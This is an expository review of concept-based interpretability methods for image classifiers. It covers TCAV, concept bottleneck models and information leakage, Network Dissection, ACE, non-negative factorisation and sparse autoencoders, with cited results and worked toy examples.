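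For TCAV, they trained a vector for each of 32 concepts on each collection. The vectors detected their concepts well, with average scores of 92.0 and 88.1 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. But the average cosine between the two vectors for the same concept was only about 0.08. This layer has 512 coordinates, and random vectors of that length typically have cosines of about 0.04 in magnitude, so the two vectors for "rock" or "bag" pointed in almost unrelated directions.

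Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the vectors but not the TCAV scores, and two dissimilar vectors could still give the same score. According to the paper's supplement, the vectors came from the layer just before the class scores, where the TCAV score depends only on the sign of a dot product. The result is still a problem for the method, because a user who reads "sensitive to rock" assumes that "rock" means roughly the same thing whichever photographs of rocks the analyst chose.

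They recommend using labelled images that resemble the network's training data, and the supplement describes a way to check this. For each dataset, they retrained only the network's last layer to reproduce its original predictions. The retrained layer matched those predictions for 75.7% of images with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal, even though it could use all the features, not just the named concepts. An explanation built on Pascal's concepts is unlikely to do better.

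### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

Many concepts are harder to learn than the classes they explain, so Ramaswamy and colleagues doubt that a network first recognises a bed and then infers a bedroom, even if "bed" explains "bedroom". They trained linear classifiers to detect concepts from the features of an ImageNet network, and measured how well each classifier ranked pictures with the concept above those without it. They adjusted the results so that common and rare concepts were comparable.

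| Labelled pictures | Median for concepts | Median for classes |
|---|---|---|
| Broden (objects, parts, textures), for 365 scenes | 7.6% | 37.5% |
| CUB (bird attributes), for 200 bird species | 2.3% | 65.9% |

One method, IBD, explained the scene "bathroom" using the concepts toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door. "Bathroom" scored 43.3% for learnability, while the concepts ranged from 39.9% for toilet to 9.6% for screen door. All ten scenes examined had at least one explanatory concept that was harder to learn than the scene.

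The comparison favours the classes, because a whole network was trained to recognise them, while the concepts got only a linear classifier on another network's features. Features from the scene network gave similar results, but the concepts still had less training. A network could also make good use of poor detectors, since weak evidence of a toilet, a shower and a bathtub may together be strong evidence of a bathroom. The finding therefore makes the explanations less likely to describe what the network does, but doesn't prove them wrong. The doubt is stronger when a concept scores below 5%, and Ramaswamy and colleagues reasonably advise against using such concepts.

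### When the same analysis gives different scores

Even with the same concept pictures, a TCAV score depends on which random pictures the analyst draws. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, warn that the score may be 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They prove that, under mild conditions, the variance of a concept vector shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random pictures. Their experiments on several image networks, and on text and tabular data, followed this pattern.

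However, the variance of the TCAV score often stopped falling. They attribute this to borderline pictures, whose derivative is close to zero. A tiny change in the concept vector can switch such a picture from "positive" to "not positive", no matter how many random pictures were used to compute the vector. At the last layer, where every picture has the same derivative, the whole class switches at once and the score jumps between 0 and 1.

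Wenkmann and Garreau advise analysts who need a stable score to divide their random pictures among many runs and average the results. Analysts who need a stable *vector*, for instance to remove a bias from a network, should put all the pictures into one run. Schnoor and colleagues disagree with the first half of this advice. They train one vector on all the pictures and replace the yes-or-no count with the average of

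Φ(S(x) / τ(x)),

where τ(x) is the standard deviation of the derivative across possible samples of example pictures, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. If τ is 0.1, derivatives of −0.01 and 0.01 count as 0.46 and 0.54 instead of 0 and 1, while a derivative of 0.3 counts as almost 1. They also derive a flatter version that matches the average of many runs and has about a third less variance, assuming that the sampling errors are normally distributed.

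The two recommendations are compatible, because splitting the pictures helps only if the analyst keeps the yes-or-no count. The smooth version measures confidence that the derivative is positive, not how large the derivative is. With enough example pictures, τ becomes tiny and even a negligible positive effect counts as nearly 1. A stable vector also doesn't necessarily represent the concept it is named after. For example, an analyst who always uses the deckchairs will get a very stable vector for stripes and water.

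### How many concepts people can use

Ramaswamy and colleagues also asked whether people can use explanations that list many concepts, since existing methods use hundreds or even more than a thousand. They recruited 125 people online. Participants saw a picture of a scene with a list of concepts and marked the ones that were present. A program used these answers to compute an explanation score for each of four classes, and participants then chose the class they thought the network had predicted. One group saw ten example pictures for each class instead of concepts.

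| Explanation | Participants | Concepts recognised | Network's answer predicted | Median time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 25 | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 25 | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 50 | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Example pictures | 25 | – | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

For the concept groups, the researchers took each participant's answer to be the class with the highest explanation score, given the concepts the participant marked. They used only pictures for which the correct concepts led to the network's answer, so anyone who marked every concept correctly would have scored 100%. Participants missed or misjudged enough concepts to lower their accuracy by more than a third. Guessing would give 25%, so both kinds of explanation probably helped, but the study had no group without explanations. Accuracy was at most 4.8 points higher with concepts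 than with example pictures, a difference that could easily be due to chance with groups this small and standard deviations of 22 to 30 points.

When participants chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, knowing that longer ones matched the network more often, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 and 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that 32 is an upper limit. That exact number rests mostly on this preference, because participants' predictions were only 1.2 points worse with 32 concepts than with 8, and nobody attempted the prediction task with 64. Time is a more practical objection, since few people would spend 46 seconds ticking off concepts when looking at examples for 12 seconds works about as well.

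These explanations were weighted sums of concepts, each either present or absent in the picture. TCAV is easier to interpret because it gives one score per concept for a whole class, but readers can't use that score to work out the network's answer for a particular picture.

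## Concepts built into the classifier: concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model computes its class scores only from concept scores, so a reader who has the concept scores can work out the answer for a particular picture. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) describe a simple way to turn an ordinary network into one. They resize one layer to output one number per concept, train each number to match people's labels for that concept, and pass only these numbers to the later layers.

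Researchers had already built similar models for faces and animals by 2009, but ordinary networks soon overtook them in accuracy. Unlike TCAV, concept bottleneck models need a concept label for every training picture, though they don't need labels for new pictures.

### Two stages and three ways to train them

The first stage, g, turns a picture x into concept scores, and the second stage, f, turns the concept scores into class scores. Suppose g gives a zebra photograph 0.1 for "striped" and 0.9 for "maned", and f computes the zebra score as 4 × striped and the horse score as 2 × maned. The class scores are 0.4 for zebra and 1.8 for horse, so the model predicts "horse". A reader can see that the error comes from the low score for "striped". Changing that score to 1 raises the zebra score to 4, and the prediction becomes "zebra". Koh and colleagues call such a correction an intervention, meaning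 a change to the model's concept score rather than to the animal.

They compare three ways to train the two stages.

1. In *independent* training, g learns to predict the concept labels from the pictures, and f learns to predict the class from the true concept labels. On new pictures f has to work with g's predictions, which it never saw in training.
2. In *sequential* training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions.
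3. In *joint* training, both learn at once, by minimising the sum over all training pictures of L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σ L_j(g_j(x), c_j). Here L_Y penalises errors about the class y, L_j penalises errors about concept j, and λ sets how much the concepts count.

With λ at zero, joint training ignores the concept labels and produces an ordinary network. As λ grows, it approaches sequential training.

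### Birds and knees

Koh and colleagues tested the design on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, labelled for 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour, and on 36,369 knee X-rays, labelled for ten graded signs of arthritis such as bone spurs. The knee model predicts a severity grade from 0 to 3, and its error below is the root mean square error, in grades.

| Training | Bird species wrong | Knee grade error |
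|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary, without concepts | 17.5% | 0.441 |

The bottleneck raised the error on birds by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points but did not raise it on knees. On knees, the sequential model also matched the ordinary network with about a quarter of the training data. Koh and colleagues then pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the test pictures, and the joint model 48.2%. Several species share each concept, so a concept appears on many backgrounds and the model is less likely to link it to one of them.

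On the knee task, replacing just two predicted concepts with their true values lowered the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model did best when all ten were replaced, since its second stage had trained on true values. But a joint model with λ at 0.01 got slightly worse when given the true values, which suggests that its concept scores no longer matched the concepts they were named after.

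Koh and colleagues simulated these corrections by copying in stored labels, without a radiologist, and they say that showing a radiologist and model to be better together would need studies with people. The bird results have a more serious weakness. To clean up noisy labels, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species, so if most crows in the data had black wings, every crow counted as having them. The labels then depend only on the species, and the full list is practically enough to identify it. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) trained a second stage on the true concept labels for the birds, and it classified every bird correctly. Correcting many concepts from such a list therefore gradually gives the model the answer. Koh and colleagues do call the bird results optimistic, and they corrected a concept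 only if the relevant part was visible. The knee results are better evidence, because two patients with the same grade can have different signs.

### How a concept score can give away the class

Leakage is information about the class that a concept's score carries beyond the meaning of the concept's name. It can occur even when the model predicts every concept correctly. Suppose the only concept is "grass", and half of the zebras and half of the horses stand on grass. The horse pictures are dimmer, so g gives them less extreme scores. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), converts g's raw score z to a graded score between 0 and 1.

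| Photograph | Is there grass? | Raw score | Graded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra on bare ground | No | −2 | 0.12 |
| Horse on bare ground | No | −1 | 0.27 |
| Horse on grass | Yes | 1 | 0.73 |
| Zebra on grass | Yes | 2 | 0.88 |

If we count scores above 0.5 as "yes", g is right about the grass in all four pictures. Any rule that uses only the yes-or-no values gets just two of the four animals right. But the rule "horse if the score is between 0.2 and 0.8, otherwise zebra" gets all four right.

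Grass doesn't count towards "horse" in this model, but an explanation that reads "grass: 0.73, therefore horse" would make most readers think it does. A person who can see the grass might correct 0.73 to 1, and the model would then switch from the correct answer, "horse", to "zebra". Independent training would prevent f from learning this rule, because it would train f only on the true yes-or-no labels. Sequential and joint training would both allow it.

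Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) ran this experiment in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*, using simulated data in four clusters arranged much like the four photographs. A classifier that looks up the three most similar training examples predicted the class with 85.6% accuracy from the graded scores and 49.5% from the yes-or-no values. Guessing gives about 50%. In another dataset, where the true label of every concept was "no" for every example, accuracy was 98.1% from the graded scores and 47.4% from the yes-or-no values. A graded score depends on how far an example lies from the boundary between "no" and "yes", so scores can differ between examples on the same side.

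The same thing happens with real pictures. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a model to say whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They had removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the right value for both concepts was always "no". The model was still right 69% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The score for "is a 4" had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction in which the digit pictures vary, and that direction alone could tell odd from even 86% of the time. They used sequential training, so the first stage had learned its concepts without any information about odd and even.

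Joint training makes leakage worse, because the first stage can reduce the model's error by encoding any extra information that helps predict the class. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained knee models with a single concept each. Predicting the grade from the true value of one concept gave errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The joint models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, almost as low as the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten concepts. A radiologist who trusted such a model might wrongly conclude that one sign is nearly enough to grade a knee.

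### Where the network looks for a wing

Margeloiu and colleagues also used heatmaps to check which pixels affected each concept score in the bird models. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the map for "leg colour" did not mark the leg. Both the joint and independent models had this problem, so leakage caused by joint training can't be the whole explanation. They conclude that the concepts do not correspond to anything meaningful in the image.

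That is stronger than the evidence supports. Heatmaps have their own problems, and Margeloiu and colleagues acknowledge that existing methods may be badly suited to these models. However, *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation*, a 2023 follow-up, found similar patterns. It reports that bird concepts with similar scores often have similar maps, so a map that looks right for one concept may mislead a reader who doesn't see the others.

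The species-level labels are a likely cause. If every crow is labelled as having black legs, a network can score "black legs" correctly by recognising a crow from its beak, even when the legs aren't visible. The model would then identify the species first, infer its attributes, and use those to predict the species again. This would also fit Ramaswamy and colleagues' finding that bird attributes are much harder to learn than bird species. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) supports this explanation with chest X-rays. When every picture of a class had the same labels, the maps for all the concepts looked very similar. Labelling each picture separately seems to be the minimum needed for a "wing" concept to depend on the wing itself.

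### Three measures of leakage

Concept accuracy can't detect leakage, as the grass example shows, so three groups proposed other measures in April 2025. All three compare the model's concept scores with the true concept labels.

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, sort the concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the class, weakest first. They then train two linear classifiers, one on the true labels and one on the model's scores, to predict the class from the first concept alone, then from the first two, and so on. If the classifier trained on the model's scores does better, those scores must contain information that the true labels lack. Their measure averages these performance gaps, counting negative ones as zero, and divides the result by the average room for improvement.

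For example, suppose there are two concepts, and the true labels give 0.5 with the first and 0.9 with both, while the model's scores give 0.8 and 0.9. The gaps are 0.3 and 0, which average 0.15. The true labels average 0.7, which leaves 0.3 for improvement, so leakage is 0.15 / 0.3 = 0.5. But a linear classifier can miss some leakage. In the grass example it could only draw a single cut-off, and no cut-off gets more than three of the four pictures right.

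Parisini and colleagues use mutual information, I(a, b), which measures how much knowing a reduces uncertainty about b. Their main score for concept i is

CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i, y) − I(c_i, y)] / H(y)),

where ĉ_i is the model's score for the concept, c_i its true label, y the class and H(y) the uncertainty about the class before anyone looks at the concept. In the grass example, H(y) is 1 bit, the true label gives 0 bits and the graded score gives 1 bit, so CTL is 1, its maximum. A companion score, ICL, measures whether the model's scores reveal more about one another than the true labels do.

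Parisini and colleagues found pairs of models that were indistinguishable on ordinary tests but behaved very differently under correction. Two models of simple 3D scenes both had perfect concept accuracy and perfect class accuracy. When the researchers replaced all the concept scores with the true labels, one model's class accuracy stayed perfect and the other's fell to about 33%. Both CTL and ICL were higher for the model whose accuracy fell. Across a range of models, CTL had a correlation of 0.72 with the damage done by correction on birds and 0.49 on skin lesions, compared with 0.44 and −0.06 for an older measure. Parisini and colleagues acknowledge that damage under correction is an imperfect yardstick, since a model can leak without being harmed.

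Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, ask how much the model's scores reveal about the class to someone who already knows all the true concept labels:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

To estimate the two terms, they train one classifier on the true labels alone and another on the labels and scores together. On artificial data with known amounts of leakage, the estimates generally fell as the leakage did, but a few were negative, which is impossible for the real quantity. The measure is also zero by definition when the true labels already determine the class, as on the bird data, because the scores can't add any information about the class. This holds even if the score for "black legs" in fact records the shape of the beak. CTL could still detect this, because it measures one concept at a time.

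### Concepts from language models and image-text models

Few datasets come with 112 labels per picture, so many newer concept bottleneck models get their concepts from other AI systems. A language model is prompted for visible properties that would help identify each class. An image-text model such as CLIP, which was trained on pictures with their captions, then labels the pictures instead of human annotators. CLIP turns a picture and a phrase such as "black wings" into two vectors, and the cosine between them is the concept's score. Other versions use a detector that draws a box around each thing it finds, or ask an image-text model whether the concept is present. A linear layer then computes the class from the concepts, usually giving most of them no weight.

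Debole and colleagues checked how well these annotators agreed with existing labels. They gave every system the same concept list, so bad suggestions from a language model could not affect the results. On birds, the detector Grounding DINO had 97% precision (the share of its "yes" answers that were right) and 90% recall (the share of true cases it found), while CLIP had only 53% and 58%. On celebrity faces, the best annotator had 69% precision and 67% recall. On computer-drawn 3D shapes, CLIP had 32% precision and 30% recall, although the concepts were simple ones such as colours and shapes. Debole and colleagues suspect that the artificial pictures were too unlike the annotators' training data, and they note that larger annotators might do better.

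They then trained models on these annotations. In the table below, LF-CBM uses CLIP's scores and VLG-CBM uses Grounding DINO's boxes. The class score is F1, which combines precision and recall, and the last column is their leakage measure.

| Pictures | Source of concepts | Class F1 | Concept quality | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D shapes | Existing labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| | LF-CBM | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
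| | VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Faces | Existing labels | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| | LF-CBM | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| Birds | Existing labels | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| | LF-CBM | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 |

Debole and colleagues describe their measure of concept quality as the area under the ROC curve, for which guessing gives 0.5. Averages of 0.25 would then be much worse than guessing, which is odd, so the order of the models, which is clear enough, is safer to rely on than the exact values. Models with poor concepts often classify about as well as models with good ones, so high class accuracy is weak evidence that the concepts match their names.

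Low leakage doesn't show that a concept score measures the concept it is named for. LF-CBM has almost no leakage on birds, yet its concept scores match the concept labels worst. Leakage counts only the information about the species that the scores contain beyond what the true labels contain. The true bird labels already contain so much of this information that the scores can add little, so a score could be completely misnamed without raising the measured leakage.

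In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) identify a structural reason why the names may not matter. In several well-known versions, including LF-CBM, both stages are linear. The first multiplies the feature vector h by a matrix W_c and the second multiplies the result by W_f, which is the same as multiplying h by the single matrix W_f W_c. To see the effect in the toy classifier, whose feature vector is (1.5, 1, 0.5), suppose the concept directions are (1, 1, 0) for "striped", (0, 1, 1) for "maned" and (1, 0, 1) for "grassy".

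| | Striped | Maned | Grassy | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept score | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2 | |
| Weight for zebra | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Weight for horse | 0 | 2 | −1 | 1 |

The class scores are exactly those of the original classifier, and they would be for any other picture. We picked the three directions for easy arithmetic, and they have nothing to do with stripes or manes. Almost any other three would work just as well with different weights. The concepts can restrict the classifier only if their directions leave part of the feature space uncovered, for instance when there are fewer concepts than coordinates. In line with this, Tapli and colleagues report that replacing the concept names with random strings hardly affected accuracy.

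Their remedy is to put a nonlinear step inside the first stage, which stops the two matrices from merging. This makes accuracy depend more on the choice of concepts, but the concept scores are still graded, so they can leak information. Tapli and colleagues say that bottleneck models remain less accurate than a plain linear classifier on the same features. To narrow the gap, they train the second stage to imitate that classifier's scores. This could easily encourage leakage, since the second stage is now trained to reproduce scores that didn't come from the concepts.

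### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to pass on only yes-or-no values. In the grass example this removes the leak completely, and Lockhart and colleagues found that it reduced accuracy on their two leaky datasets to chance, the correct level without the leak. But it also discards legitimate uncertainty. They built a third dataset in which one class consisted of examples whose concept was impossible to determine, so uncertainty about the concept was the best clue to the class. Accuracy on this dataset was 99.7% with graded scores and 51.9% with yes-or-no values.

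They compromise by running the first stage many times, each time with a random part of the network switched off, and using the share of runs that answer "yes". This gave 95.2% on the third dataset and stayed at chance on the leaky ones. On a fourth dataset, where uncertainty was a subtler clue, it reached only 59.5%, against 99.5% for graded scores. It may also fail to stop some leaks. If the runs disagreed about grass in the dim horse pictures, the classifier could still infer "horse" from that uncertainty, and the explanation would still appear to be about grass.

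Yes-or-no values reduce accuracy the most when the list of concepts is incomplete. Parisini and colleagues removed a sizeable share of the concepts and trained the second stage on the true labels of the rest. Accuracy fell from 100% to 83.6% on birds and from 99.9% to 84.0% on skin lesions, which is close to the best a model restricted to correct yes-or-no values could do with the remaining concepts. Passing on probabilities instead of raw scores is a much milder restriction, but it still raised the error of Koh and colleagues' joint bird model from 19.9% to 22.4%.

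Parisini and colleagues say that independently trained yes-or-no models have no leakage by definition. They measured values close to zero, but their formula allows leakage in such models. For example, if g wrongly reports grass under every horse and is right about the zebras, a "no" always means "zebra", and CTL is about 0.31 instead of 0. Mahinpei and colleagues also found that a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts could capture more about digit pictures than one might expect. This is less surprising given that 20 yes-or-no answers have over a million combinations.

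Another remedy is to pass the extra information to the second stage openly, through a *side channel* of unnamed numbers alongside the concepts. This doesn't reduce accuracy and usually improves it. The side channel is meant to keep the extra information out of the named concepts by giving the model another place to put it. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this with three simulated concepts, one of them unlabelled, and an extra unit to hold it. The extra unit didn't reliably pick up the missing concept, and sometimes it carried information about the other two. Koh and colleagues had foreseen a related problem. A person who corrects the value for "striped" can't be sure that the side channel doesn't also carry information about stripes.

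Researchers can at least measure how much a side channel matters. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (2023) trains models with side channels of up to 64 units and tests how their answers change when someone corrects the concepts, falsifies them or tampers with the side channel. If falsifying the concepts barely changes the answers, the model isn't using them, even if its explanations list them. A side channel that people can switch off and test seems clearly better than the same information hidden in the score for "grass".

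Better annotation reduces accuracy less than the other remedies do. In Debole and colleagues' comparison, the model trained on existing labels had the best class score on shapes and birds, and was at most four points behind on faces. But someone has to label every training picture for every concept. Better labels also don't eliminate leakage, since the face model trained on existing labels still had a leakage score of 0.41.

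Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, questions whether leakage always needs a remedy. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. If a list leaves out "scales", a model that has to recognise reptiles can be accurate only if that information gets through in some other way. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the model remains accurate and still improves when people correct its concepts. To train for this, he proposes also penalising the class errors that the model makes when all the concepts are set to their true values.

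This is a good argument for people who mainly want an accurate classifier that accepts corrections, though it is less convincing about explanation. Espinosa Zarlenga says that a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either if its concepts are incomplete. But if the second stage receives only yes-or-no values that represent only the concepts they are named for, those values fully account for the answer, even when it is wrong. A reader could see why the model would call some reptiles amphibians.

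Concept embedding models give each concept a whole vector instead of a single score. Parisini and colleagues' study of these models suggests how widely the two aims can diverge. They cite earlier results in which such models classified birds about as accurately after losing up to 90% of their labelled concepts. They also found that the ones with more leakage may respond better to corrections. A model can therefore pass Espinosa Zarlenga's test even when its answer depends mostly on information that no named concept describes.

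## Features found inside the network

The designers of a concept bottleneck model choose its concepts in advance, and the concept scores often also carry other information. Researchers can instead take an ordinary trained network, look for the units it uses, and then ask whether people have names for them.

Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, calls such units *emergent* concepts. A concept is emergent if the network learned it in training, nobody built it in, and it isn't one of the labelled classes. For example, a network trained to recognise hangars and airfields may learn to detect aeroplanes without ever having "aeroplane" as a label. Class labels don't count because people trained the network to predict them, so pointing to "zebra" doesn't tell us what a zebra classifier learned in order to recognise zebras. Räz is most interested in concepts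 that help with several classes, because they suggest that the network has learned relations between concepts, such as that cats and dogs both have fur.

### Matching single neurons to labelled regions

In this literature, a *neuron* is usually one coordinate of a layer's feature vectors. It has one value for each patch of a picture, and these values form a coarse map of where the neuron responds. In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues compared such maps with the labels in Broden, a collection of pictures in which most pixels are labelled with terms such as "cat", "leg" and "black".

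1. For each neuron k, they find the value T_k that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all the pictures.
2. They enlarge the neuron's map of each picture x to full size and mark the region M_k(x) where the value is at least T_k.
3. They compare the marked regions with the regions L_c(x) that have the label c, using the overlap score

   IoU = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|,

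   which is the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one.
4. If the score is above 0.04, the neuron counts as a detector for c. If several labels pass, the neuron gets the one with the highest score.

Suppose a neuron's marked regions cover 100,000 pixels and the striped regions cover 400,000. If 60,000 of the marked pixels are striped, the score is 60,000 / 440,000, or 0.14. If only 20,000 are striped, the score is 20,000 / 480,000, or 0.042, and the neuron still counts as a stripe detector even though 80% of the area it marks isn't striped. Bau and colleagues report that using other thresholds changes the number of detectors but not which networks have more of them.

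Networks trained to recognise scenes had more detectors than networks trained to recognise objects. Bau and colleagues suggest this is because a scene contains many objects, so detecting objects helps to recognise the scene. The object detectors in scene networks are good candidates for emergent concepts, since the training labels named only scenes. A network trained to add colour to greyscale pictures had almost no colour detectors, because its input contained no colour.

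Bau and colleagues also tested whether single neurons match concepts better than other directions among feature vectors do. They took a layer of 256 neurons in AlexNet and applied a random rotation, which replaces each coordinate with a mixture of all 256. If the next layer reverses the rotation, the network's outputs stay the same. After the rotation, the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Neurons therefore match nameable concepts much more often than random directions do, although carefully chosen directions might do better than neurons. Because the rotated network is exactly as accurate as the original, the test also shows that accuracy doesn't indicate how readable a network's features are.

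Network Dissection checked its labels by showing people the image regions where a neuron responded most strongly and asking whether a phrase described most of them. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, people had already accepted handwritten descriptions for 194 of the 256 neurons. For those 194, they accepted 71% of Network Dissection's labels, while a second group accepted 91% of the handwritten descriptions. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Network Dissection's labels probably did worse there because Broden has few words for the simple colours and textures that those neurons respond to.

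### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Some neurons don't fit a single label. Bau and colleagues found one in GoogLeNet that responds to white ellipsoids and to jets. Räz describes another, reported by Goh and colleagues, that responds to a mix of cats and cars. Researchers call such neurons *polysemantic*, and call a unit that responds to only one kind of thing *monosemantic*. *CoSy* (2024) points out that Network Dissection can give each neuron only one concept. It might label the cat-and-car neuron "cat", which wouldn't explain why the neuron also responds to cars.

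A neuron may respond to several unrelated features because the network has more features to represent than it has neurons, so it represents several features with the same neurons. Researchers call this *superposition*. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents stripes by the direction (1, 0), wheels by (0, 1) and snow by (1, 1). The first neuron responds to stripes and snow, and the second to wheels and snow. Because each direction has a clear meaning and the neurons don't, researchers moved from labelling neurons to searching for directions.

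### Clustering pieces of pictures

TCAV also uses directions, but someone has to think of each concept first. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019), Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues automated this step with a method called ACE.

1. ACE takes about 50 pictures of a class and cuts each into superpixels three times, into 15, 50 and 80 pieces, to capture textures, parts and whole objects.
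2. It enlarges each piece to the size of a full picture and runs it through the network to get a feature vector.
3. It clusters the feature vectors with k-means and discards pieces that lie far from the centre of their cluster. Each remaining cluster is a concept.
4. It computes a TCAV score for each concept, with the pieces as the example pictures.

When Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to Inception V3, the most important concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys, not the ball. They inspected 50 training pictures of basketball and found jerseys in 48. A TCAV user would have found this only if they had thought to test jerseys.

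A TCAV score measures only the effect of a tiny change, so the researchers also tested the concepts by changing pictures. Removing the five most important concepts made the network misclassify more than 80% of the pictures it had classified correctly. They then placed pieces from a class's four most important concepts at random on a blank background. For 20 of the 100 classes, including zebra, the network classified more than 80% of these collages correctly. Zebra skin was apparently enough for it to recognize a zebra, even without legs or a head in the right place. These results are strong evidence that the pieces affect the network's classifications, but they don't show which property of zebra skin is responsible.

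The weakest step is the enlargement. A small piece of grass stretched to fill the whole picture may be unlike anything in the network's training data, so its feature vector could differ from that of the same grass within a photograph.

### Splitting feature vectors into non-negative parts

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, object that ACE discards pieces without showing how much of the network's answer depended on them. Their method works directly on the patches' feature vectors. It stacks these as the rows of a matrix V and looks for matrices S and P with no negative entries such that

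V = SP + U,

with the leftover U as small as possible. Each row of P is a direction, or concept, and each row of S states how much of each concept a patch contains.

Here is the best solution with two concepts for the toy classifier's zebra photograph.

| Patch | Feature vector | Amount of (1, 0, 0) | Amount of (0, 1, 0) | Leftover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 0, 0) | 4 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (2, 2, 0) | 2 | 2 | (0, 0, 0) |
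| 3 | (0, 2, 0) | 0 | 2 | (0, 0, 0) |
| 4 | (0, 0, 2) | 0 | 0 | (0, 0, 2) |
| Average | (1.5, 1, 0.5) | 1.5 | 1 | (0, 0, 0.5) |

If the network ends with an average and a single linear layer, each class score is exactly the sum of a part from the concepts and a part from the leftover. The concepts contribute 1.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 4 to the zebra score, which is all of it. They contribute 1.5 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = 0.5 to the horse score, and the leftover contributes the other 0.5. A user can therefore see how much the explanation omits, which ACE doesn't show.

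Zhang and colleagues compared non-negative factorisation with clustering and with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions that lose the least information and allows negative amounts. PCA reproduced the network's outputs best, non-negative factorisation came close, and clustering did worst. They then showed 157 people a picture with one concept highlighted and asked which of five sets of example pictures illustrated the same concept, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

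| Network and pictures | Factorisation | Clustering | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

The difference between factorisation and clustering was significant only for Inception V3, but factorisation beat PCA every time. PCA's directions were the most faithful but the hardest for people to recognise. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the network's coordinates are never negative, so a PCA direction such as "more eyes, less mouth" mixes what the network records separately. On ImageNet, people who saw PCA concepts were about as confident as those who saw the other concepts, so asking users whether they understood a concept wouldn't have revealed the problem.

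### A large dictionary with few entries in use

In this study, Zhang and colleagues used ten concepts per class, far fewer than the number of coordinates. If a network packs in more features than it has neurons, we need more directions than coordinates. A *sparse autoencoder* provides them. It is a small extra network that rewrites each feature vector h as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

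z = TopK(Eh), ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m.

The matrix E turns h into m numbers, and TopK keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. Researchers usually call each dictionary entry d_j a feature. Training adjusts E and the dictionary to minimize the squared reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖². Older versions keep all the numbers and add a penalty proportional to their sum. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) notes that this penalty suppresses weaker features. Researchers first built these autoencoders to study language models and have since applied them to image networks.

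*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a sparse autoencoder for a ResNet-18, whose feature vectors normally have 512 coordinates. The autoencoder's dictionary has 16,384 entries, of which at most 16 are active for any picture.

The method assumes that few features occur together. In the earlier layer with two neurons, the vector (3, 3) could mean three units of snow, or three of stripes plus three of wheels. Both descriptions reproduce the vector perfectly, so the vector alone isn't enough to tell which is right. An autoencoder that allows only one active entry will represent it as snow, which is usually right if the assumption holds but wrong for a safari van painted with zebra stripes.

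### How single-minded the features are

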